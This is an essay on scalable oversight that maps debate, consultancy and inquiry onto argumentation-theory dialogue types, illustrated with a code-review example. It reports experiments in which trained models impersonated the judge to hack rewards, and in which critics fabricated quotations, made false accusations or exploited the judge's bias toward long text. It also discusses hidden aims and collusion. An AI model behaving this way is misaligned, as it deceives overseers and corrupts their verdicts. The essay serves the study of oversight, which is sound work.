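# Which Kind of Dialogue AI-Assisted Verification Should Be

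## Scalable oversight and the types of dialogue

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for a weaker overseer to reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. The overseer, called the judge, may be a person or a weaker model, and must reach a verdict on some claim. Many proposed methods are conversations. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. Researchers in argumentation theory, which draws on philosophy, linguistics and computer science, were studying such conversations long before language models existed. They sort conversations into dialogue types by purpose, give each type its own rules, and examine what goes wrong when one type turns into another.

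A judge needs the conversation because the answer alone often doesn't contain enough information to evaluate it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe users who receive arguments they could not have produced themselves. Reading such an argument does not tell them whether to accept its conclusion. A reviewer can easily compare two entries in a conference schedule, but may lack the attention, knowledge or time to verify a long proof in one pass. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since an explanation can sound right without describing how the model reached its answer. The judge can still test the content by questioning a premise, asking for the support behind a step, proposing a counterexample or requesting a test to run.

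Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues put it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline to compare with debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how their consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was correct in half of the cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it produced. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

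### A code change to review

Suppose a model submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program's shared code that needs approval. The change lets customers of a web service download their stored documents by typing a file name. The model claims that the change introduces no security flaw, and a reviewer less capable than the model must decide whether to approve it.

The worry is realistic. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI coding agents. A small set of weaknesses recurred in these, including injection flaws, where a program executes hostile input as a command, and path traversal. The download feature is prone to path traversal, since a customer who types a name beginning with "../" may get outside the documents folder and read someone else's files.

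The volume of code to review makes the reviewer's position worse. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. They also note that the reviewer has an advantage, because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a well-aimed guess and a check.

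That advantage works in only one direction. "No security flaw" is a claim about every input an attacker might try, so one working attack refutes it, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, mistaking "we found no flaw" for "there is no flaw". The kind of conversation determines which of these conclusions it can support.

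### The Walton and Krabbe typology

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published the standard classification of dialogue types in 1995. They define each type by its initial situation, the participants' own goals and the goal of the dialogue as a whole. The table follows Walton's revised version in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

| Dialogue type | Initial situation | Participants' goals | Goal of the dialogue |
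|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis, or show that the evidence is insufficient |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Acquire or give information | Exchange information |
| Deliberation | Dilemma or practical choice | Co-ordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available course of action |

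The other three types matter less for oversight:

- Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims at a settlement both sides can live with.
- Eristic dialogue, of which the quarrel is the familiar case, starts from personal conflict, and each side tries to hit out at the other.
- Discovery dialogue, a later addition by McBurney and Parsons, starts from facts in need of explanation and aims to choose the best hypothesis for testing.

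*Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) reproduces a grid from the 1995 book. The grid classifies dialogues by their starting point and by how much the participants want to settle. The starting point may be a conflict, an open problem or an uneven spread of information. Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking all aim at a stable resolution but start from different points. Inquiry and deliberation both start from an open problem, but deliberation aims only for a practical decision.

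The same code change can call for different types of dialogue. Two engineers who have no view on whether the download feature is safe, and want to find out, could begin an inquiry. Once the model has asserted that the feature is safe and the reviewer doubts it, their opinions conflict, and persuasion fits. If the reviewer only wants to know which function handles file names, the dialogue is information-seeking. Whether to merge before Friday's release is a matter for deliberation. Aberdein, following Krabbe, describes a similar progression for a mathematical proof, which colleagues look for together, defend against sceptics and finally teach to students.

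The participants' goals can differ from the goal of the dialogue even when nothing has gone wrong. In a persuasion dialogue, each side wants to win, while the dialogue as a whole is supposed to resolve the disagreement. Even information-seeking dialogue does not presuppose candour. The original 1995 table, which Walton and Macagno (2007) reprint in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, lists both hiding and passing on personal knowledge among the participants' aims in that type.

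All of these types are normative models of how a conversation with a given purpose ought to go, and real conversations need not match any of them exactly. Walton and Macagno list several mixtures, such as the committee meeting, which is mainly deliberation but can include every other type, and the public debate, which is persuasion with some of the freedom of a quarrel. The models are useful as a standard of comparison. Walton describes a study in which Lamiani and colleagues compared transcripts of 30 consultations between doctors and haemophilia patients with the deliberation model. They found at least one deliberation dialogue in 80% of the consultations and used the mismatches to suggest how doctors could do better. An oversight transcript can fall short of its model in the same way, and a designer would want to know how.

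### Stages and the burden of proof

Formally, Walton treats a dialogue as a triple (O, A, C) of an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. In the opening stage, the participants settle the type of dialogue, its purpose and, in persuasion and inquiry, the proposition at issue. In the argumentation stage, they make moves under a protocol, the rules for which moves a participant may make at each point. The closing stage determines the outcome. Some of the weaker consultations in the haemophilia study had no opening or no closing stage.

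Skipping the opening would cause problems in the code review, because "no security flaw" is vague until someone says which attackers count and whether a weakness in an older library that the change now exposes counts too. If this is left unsettled and the reviewer finds that a logged-in customer can read another customer's invoices, the model can reply that its claim covered only attacks by outsiders. Walton argues for fixing the issue at the start because otherwise the discussion wanders, or the parties pass the burden of proof back and forth and never conclude.

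The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim, together with the standard the support must meet. Walton defines a global burden as a set {P, T, S}, where P is the set of participants, T is the proposition that a designated participant must prove or cast doubt on, and S is the standard of proof. The global burden applies throughout the dialogue. A local burden applies to a single move, as when a participant makes an assertion and the other side asks for reasons.

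The standards come from law. A *preponderance of the evidence* requires only that a proposition be more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard, and *beyond reasonable doubt* is higher still. A reviewer who ends up 80% confident that the download feature is safe has enough for a preponderance but would struggle to call it safe beyond reasonable doubt.

Who bears the burden can matter as much as how high the standard is. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three things that lawyers often run together:

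- The burden of persuasion determines who loses if doubt remains at the end. Once allocated, it stays put.
- The burden of production determines who must offer some evidence before a point counts as an issue at all. The standard for it is low.
- The tactical burden lies on whoever would probably lose if the argument stopped now, so it can change sides many times.

In their murder example, the prosecution must prove the killing and the intent, but it does not have to anticipate every possible defence. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the prosecution has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence.

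In the merge example, leftover doubt counts against the change if the model bears the burden of persuasion for "no flaw", but in its favour if the reviewer bears the burden for "there is a flaw", even though the evidence is the same. The arrangement from criminal law is a compromise in which the reviewer would raise a specific suspicion, such as a file name beginning with "../", and the model would then have to show that it is unfounded. The model would not have to refute every conceivable attack in advance. But the reviewer, who is the weaker party, would have to think of the possible flaws, and any the reviewer missed would never be raised.

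The burden of proof also differs by dialogue type. In persuasion, the opening stage may place it on one side or both. Inquiry has no opposing sides, and its standard of proof is very high because the aim is to avoid reopening the question later. In information-seeking, the burden of proof matters little until someone questions the reliability of the information. Deliberation has no global burden. Participants must be ready to justify their proposals, but the group should choose the best one even if it is only marginally better than the rest. For example, if the code now in use leaks documents freely and a change closes that hole but leaves a smaller one, merging the change could be the right decision even though "no security flaw" is false.

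### Commitment stores and the car-safety exchange

During the argumentation stage, a commitment store keeps a public record of what each participant has asserted or conceded. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, assumes no connection between this record and what the participant believes. His example is an accused person who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Commitment stores therefore suit AI systems well, because a judge usually has no dependable way to find out what a model believes, if it believes anything, but can read its commitments in the transcript.

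According to Prakken, commitment stores let one party hold the other to consistency, supply premises that the other party has already accepted, and can determine when a dialogue ends and who has won. The five moves below are common to most formal systems of persuasion. C stands for the speaker's store, p for a proposition and S for a set of reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store |
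|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | C becomes C ∪ {p} |
| why p | Challenges p and asks for grounds | C stays the same |
| p since S | Offers S as grounds for p | C gains at least the premises in S |
| concede p | Admits p | C becomes C ∪ {p} |
| retract p | Withdraws p | C becomes C − {p} |

Prakken illustrates them with a short exchange between Paul and Olga. Paul claims that his car is safe, and "safe" enters his store. Olga asks why, which changes neither store. Paul replies that the car has an airbag, so "airbag" is added to his store. Olga concedes that it has an airbag, which adds "airbag" to her store as well, and then claims that the car is not safe. When Paul asks why, she cites recent newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause.

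Paul concedes that the newspapers printed this but denies that it proves anything, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Argumentation theorists call such a reply an undercutting counterargument, because it attacks the step from Olga's premise to her conclusion. Both of Olga's counterarguments are rebutting ones, which argue for the opposite conclusion. She does not answer Paul's objection but gives another reason, that the car's maximum speed is very high. Paul then retracts his claim.

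At the end, Paul's store contains the airbag, the existence of the newspaper reports and the unreliability of newspapers. Olga's contains the airbag, the reports, the high speed and the claim "not safe". In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, where the parties' own commitments settle the outcome, Paul's retraction ends the dialogue and Olga wins.

Olga won without Paul ever challenging the step from a high top speed to an unsafe car. In the version that Walton prints, Paul does not give in. He cites a consumer magazine that rates the car as safe, and when Olga persists, he adds that rapid acceleration sometimes helps a driver avoid an accident. The car and the objection are the same in both versions, but only one version has a winner. The commitment stores record what the two speakers had accepted by the end, and a more stubborn or better-informed Paul would have accepted something different.

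Paul's first argument, "safe since it has an airbag", also has a gap, the unstated premise that cars with airbags are usually safe. In Walton and Krabbe's own system, as Prakken explains in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, the speaker becomes committed to the missing conditional "if it has an airbag, then it is safe", and the other party must concede or challenge it as well as the stated premise. A code reviewer would benefit from the same rule. Suppose the model's argument is that the download feature is safe since every file name passes through a cleaning function. The reviewer can confirm in a minute that every name does pass through it, but any flaw is probably in the unstated premise that the function catches every dangerous name.

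*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) applies Prakken's system to free-text debates on British politics between people and language models. A language model classifies each sentence as a type of move and updates the stores, so the record's accuracy depends on that classification. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts ranked all nine model configurations above every human debater, but the models did substantially worse when they were ranked by formal wins. Sounding persuasive and extracting a concession are evidently different skills, and success at either doesn't establish that a debater is right.

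### Several dialogues in one oversight method

Paul and Olga have one conversation between them. An oversight method usually contains several, and each can be of a different type.

In a debate over the code change, one model argues that the change is safe and another that it is not. Their opinions conflict, as persuasion requires, but each is trying to convince the judge, not the other model. A longer list of Walton's, which Aberdein also reproduces, includes debate as a separate type of dialogue. The participants' goal is to persuade a third party, and the goal of the dialogue as a whole is to air the strongest arguments on both sides. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition of debate, neither model can switch answers, so the exchange could never end as Paul and Olga's did. It belongs with what Prakken calls conflict resolution, where a third party can decide the outcome even if the disputants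 still disagree, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end.

The exchange between a model and the judge is a separate dialogue. When the reviewer asks what the cleaning function does, the same words may be a plain request for information or the first step in testing the model's claim. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic, a model that agrees or disagrees with the proposed answer, helped only where the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify instead of testimony to summarise. In the typology, a judge who summarises the testimony is seeking information from the critic when they should be challenging its statements.

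The judge then has to decide. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge only labels an answer correct or incorrect. The code reviewer can merge or reject the change, but she can also ask for another test or switch the feature on for a few customers first. A verdict that the model has defended its claim informs her deliberation, but she still has to choose among these options.

The typology also relies on the participants' goals, which may be hard to identify in a trained model. The obvious place to look is the model's instructions. The prompt in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) instructs each debater to argue for its assigned answer "regardless of whether or not you think it is true". The instructed goal is to win, as expected in persuasion. Jiang and colleagues instead propose a collaborative protocol in which both models share the aim of finding the correct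 answer and may change their minds. Going by the instructions, this is close to an inquiry, but Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the models generally follow them.

Training can undermine that assumption. A developer might keep the collaborative instructions but reward both models whenever the judge accepts their joint answer. The models are then told to conduct an inquiry but rewarded for persuading the judge, and they receive the same reward for a shared mistake that the judge fails to notice. Elasky and colleagues, who study the judge's verdict as a source of reward, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. How far such a reward changes a model's behaviour has to be tested and can't be inferred from the prompt. A model rewarded in training for every merged change may respond to the reviewer's questions as an advocate would,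 even if its prompt asks it only for information.

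## Persuasion: two models argue before a judge

An overseer who can't stop a model from arguing like an advocate can have a second model argue against it. This is the idea behind debate, which has most of the features of a persuasion dialogue. The features it lacks affect how much we should trust a verdict.

### How far a debate is a persuasion dialogue

In Prakken's formal sense, a persuasion dialogue has a topic, which is one or more disputed propositions. Proponents hold a positive view of the topic and opponents doubt it. Any other participants are third parties, whom he assumes to be neutral. Outcome rules determine the winners and losers. A debate over the code change fits this definition. The topic is "the change introduces no security flaw", one model is the proponent, another is the opponent, and the reviewer is the third party.

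Olga had to convince Paul, but a debating model has to convince the reviewer, not its opponent. This difference separates debate from persuasion in Walton's longer list, which Aberdein reproduces. A debater that comes to accept its opponent's point has no reason to admit this unless a denial would look bad. It can also gain by belittling its opponent, as in a quarrel, which would be a poor way to win the opponent over.

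Debaters also don't have to believe their side. In many experiments, researchers assign the sides, so one model must defend a false answer. After Bowman's (2023) talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a listener objected that people looking for the truth usually prefer something like peer review, where authors believe what they claim. Bowman replied that if a person wants to argue for something, we can trust that they believe it, but we shouldn't assume this of a language model. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), instead lets both agents choose their answers, and they may choose the same one.

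It helps to fix the two sides in advance, however they come about. Irving and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only four pixels, which the agents took turns revealing. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 59.7% when the liar could leave the digit open and win through any mistake by the judge.

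Naming the digit works like an entry in a commitment store, since the liar can no longer switch to whichever digit fits the revealed pixels. In the code review, the opponent should likewise have to name an attack, such as a file name that opens another customer's invoice, instead of hinting that the change looks risky.

### Why only one side can win

Under Prakken's outcome rules, a dialogue has a winner exactly when it has a loser, and nobody can be both. Two-person persuasion is therefore a zero-sum game, because the two scores always add up to zero if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and an undecided dialogue as 0 for both. The rules also require the winner to end with the view it started with, so a winning proponent is still committed to the topic and a winning opponent is still not committed to it.

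Prakken suggests that this may be the main feature that distinguishes persuasion from information-seeking, deliberation and inquiry. In those types, the participants can succeed or fail together. Two engineers inquiring into the download feature both succeed if they find the flaw and both fail if they miss it.

Irving and colleagues build the same opposition into training by having each agent maximise its own probability of winning. If the judge sides with the proponent with probability p, the opponent wins with probability 1 − p, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Each agent therefore has a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument, which it would not have if the two shared a reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty to apply beforehand, and they saw a danger that the agents could collude on lies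 that sound consistent.

The zero-sum property doesn't guarantee that the winner is right, because it concerns only payoffs. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that one can view any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it. This works well for Go, because even a novice can count the final score. A code review has no final score, only the reviewer's verdict, so we need an argument for why the truthful side should tend to get it.

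### The argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on one claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a state where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

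"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip with each statement, so the debate must continue, even if the judge feels sure, until the losing agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

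Alice and Bob don't list every argument for and against each place, because the tree of possible arguments and replies is far too large to show anyone. Instead, they follow one path through it, and each picks its strongest reply at every step. If both choose well, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree, since an agent with a better reply elsewhere would have used it. For the same reason, an agent that changes its answer halfway loses. If Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii, Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska.

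Now suppose that the download feature has a flaw. Its cleaning function deletes "../" from file names but goes through each name only once. The debate might run as follows:

1. The proponent argues that no customer can leave the documents folder, since the function deletes "../" wherever it occurs.
2. The opponent answers that a customer can type "....//" followed by the path to someone else's invoice.
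3. The proponent replies that the function will find the "../" inside that name and delete it.
4. The opponent agrees, but points out that the characters left over form a new "../".

The reviewer would probably not have thought of this attack, but she can type the name into a test copy of the service and see whether the invoice opens. If it does, that one attack is enough to refute the proponent.

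If the feature is safe, the debate is less conclusive, since failed attacks don't prove safety. The proponent's best evidence is that a capable opponent didn't find an attack, even though finding one would have won the debate. How strong this evidence is depends on the opponent. Irving and colleagues need the two agents to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They propose to match the agents by training a model against a copy of itself. But copies probably share blind spots, and an attack that neither copy knows will never come up.

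### What the argument assumes about the judge

The debate about "....//" went well because it ended in something the reviewer could check. Suppose instead that the flaw depends on how another company's server rewrites file names before they reach the service. The two models make opposite claims about that server, and the reviewer can't test either. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar worry about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. They argue that a judge could still check one small inference without understanding all the words, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this.

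The judge must also follow the argument rather than her prior opinion. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A reviewer who has always heard that her web framework makes file names safe might dismiss the "....//" attack without running it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, or training people to judge.

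Another premise is that the judge applies an unusual scoring rule, under which an agent loses if its opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its points, even if the others stand. Michael and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that an optimal debater would then never lie, provided that lies are easier to refute than truths. Their own experiments depart from this rule.

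The rule can fail badly in the code review when the debaters are imperfect. Suppose the opponent describes two attacks. The first is imaginary, but the second works. The opponent loses under the rule, and the reviewer merges a change that leaks invoices. A real reviewer should still reject the change. The problem doesn't arise in the theory because an ideal opponent would have mentioned only the working attack.

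Finally, a judge must be able to leave the question open. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Bowman wants a judge to stay at 50–50 when neither side has given fully satisfactory evidence, even if one argued much better. A careful reviewer may often remain undecided about a claim as broad as "no security flaw".

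### Judges who lack the text and judges who lack ability

Early experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used two-choice reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose, which a tool checked against the original. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Language-model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time.

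A judge who can't see the story gains a lot from a well-chosen quotation. A code reviewer has the code but can't see what is wrong with it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of disadvantage on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but had little or no advantage when the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

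Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case in May 2026, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, was the same procedure without the critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for the verdict "incorrect" combines the share of solutions judged incorrect that really are incorrect with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "correct", so a judge who approves everything does poorly. The last column of the table shows how often the judges who reached a right verdict had done some checking of their own.

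| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
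| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where debate would help. The gain on code also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

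Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more correct ones. Approving a wrong solution is the mistake a code reviewer most wants to avoid. In the strongest pairing on code, judges did not do significantly better with two consultants independently arguing for the proposed solution than with one.

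It is less clear that the exchange of arguments helped. When Elasky and colleagues kept only the opening statements, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The debate was also not zero-sum, because the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win or both could lose. The benefit to the judges came from a competent second opinion. The results give little support to the idea that truth emerges as two opponents pursue one line of argument.

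Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. The tasks were also easier to settle than a security review, because a solution to a programming problem counts as correct if it passes the tests, but passing tests can't settle a claim of "no security flaw".

### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues focused mainly on belief bias in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They recruited 507 people for five experimental conditions. About half of each group started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them.

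In the basic debate condition, each person picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The first result is encouraging, since people gave up mistaken beliefs. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. A significant gain in one group but not in the other does not by itself show that the two methods differ.

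Two findings fit the remedies proposed for weak judges. First, when Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. Second, confident judges were more often right. After the debate, 61.3% of the people who judged alone or in discussion groups were correct, compared with 75% of those among them who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident, so a reviewer who relied on those alone would leave most questions open.

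Model judges did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could still be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate did little for the larger models because they already knew most of the facts. That explanation agrees with the earlier finding that debate helps most when the judge lacks information.

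The researchers also told some model judges to adopt a true or a false belief before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate when given the true belief and less accurate when given the false one, as someone with belief bias would. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to say what this means for beliefs that a model really holds, because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

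Carro and colleagues suggest that another result could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in being right gave in more often (25.8%) than a judge who was alone in being wrong (17.7%). The pattern was reversed in panels of different models. The result is a reason for caution about panels of identical judges, but it bears only indirectly on debate, because the judges were giving in to a majority, whereas debaters are rewarded for exposing each other's errors.

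### Debaters much stronger than the judge

Scalable oversight is meant for models that are much more capable than their judges, so it matters how judges' accuracy changes as the gap widens. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller.

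Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap directly. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating G and the model under oversight has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for overseeing and another for resisting oversight, then plotted both against the model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on users' votes.

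In debate, the judges' rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' result because debate is adversarial. As both debaters improve, the honest one's gains roughly cancel out the dishonest one's. These results are encouraging for the zero-sum design, although the judges' rating also stayed mostly flat on one of the four question sets.

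They then used the fitted lines to predict how well a weak model could oversee one that is 400 points stronger in general ability, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape.

Debate's apparent lead over the other three games is misleading, because a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games. At a 400-point gap, debate is predicted to do 1.7 percentage points better than a coin toss. The results are also uncertain because the models were playing roles assigned by a prompt, and the study set aside the possibility of two advanced debaters working together to deceive the judge.

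### Does rewarding the winner reward the truth?

A debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, and the judge can be wrong. Training might therefore produce models that are good at persuading judges regardless of the facts. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They reply that every trick gives the opponent something to expose, and that the opponent is rewarded for exposing it. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can also teach it to fool whatever assigns the reward.

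The experiments described so far tested models without training them on the judge's verdicts. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported what happens when a judge's verdicts are the reward, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

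The objection proved right when the model had no opponent, as its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was higher when the judge favoured the solution less. Impersonating the judge did not become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

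The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also mention a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

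Matters got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that its opponent had misread the problem. Allowing the first model a rebuttal brought accuracy close to the normal judge's level, though the rebuttals used words in capitals and made accusations against the critic. Walton and Macagno describe this quarrelsome side of debate. Rebuttals made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but those critics had not been trained to win and had less to gain from bluffing.

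Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested whether instructions can keep a critic honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic was trained with the same reward under both prompts, and by the end of training it behaved the same way under both. It often conceded at first but rarely did later. In this experiment, the reward rather than the instructions determined what type of dialogue the critic was in.

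On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the reply. Both the mathematics experiment and Khan and colleagues' comparison of debaters with consultants suggest that an opponent restrains a persuasive model. So far, only word limits, rebuttals and a judge who checks restrain the opponent. In the code review, this is a reason to require the opponent to submit an attack the reviewer can run, because long or emphatic text can't make a failed attack work. The requirement is less helpful to the proponent of a safe change, who has nothing comparable to submit.

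A debater that wins with true statements can still choose which ones to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a debater can use this choice to pursue a hidden aim without reducing its chance of winning. For example, the model defending the download feature could be right that the feature is safe, but choose true arguments that also make the reviewer less inclined to test the model's next change.

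## Inquiry: models look for the answer together

A debater has no reason to mention facts that help its opponent. In an inquiry, nobody has a side to defend, so the participants can pool what they know and look for the answer together. Several researchers have proposed inquiry as a better basis than persuasion for joint reasoning or oversight. Inquiry removes the reward for winning, but it also leaves no opponent, so the judge depends much more on whether the models are honest and good at correcting each other.

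### What an inquiry demands

Walton sets a very high standard of proof for inquiry, so participants may reason only from premises they can firmly accept. In medicine, for example, researchers might agree in advance to accept only evidence from randomised trials.

An inquiry can also end by showing that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the safety of the download feature depends on how another company's server rewrites file names. Two debaters would still have to make opposite claims about it, but models in an inquiry can report that the question is open and tell the reviewer what to ask the other company. Walton requires an exhaustive search before an inquiry can reach this conclusion, so a quick look at the code is not enough.

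The high standard of proof also affects which claims are worth investigating. Two models will rarely be able to prove that there is no security flaw, but they may be able to prove from the code of the cleaning function that no file name lets a customer reach files outside the documents folder.

Inquiry allows some moves that persuasion does not. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, point out that in formal persuasion dialogues each participant builds its own arguments and can't attack them. In an inquiry, several participants can contribute premises to one argument, and they may attack their own arguments. For example, one model may have noticed that the cleaning function goes through each file name only once. Another may know that deleting some characters can push the remaining ones together into a new "../".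 Neither observation is enough for an attack, but together they produce the attack that begins with "....//". The model that first called the feature safe may present it.

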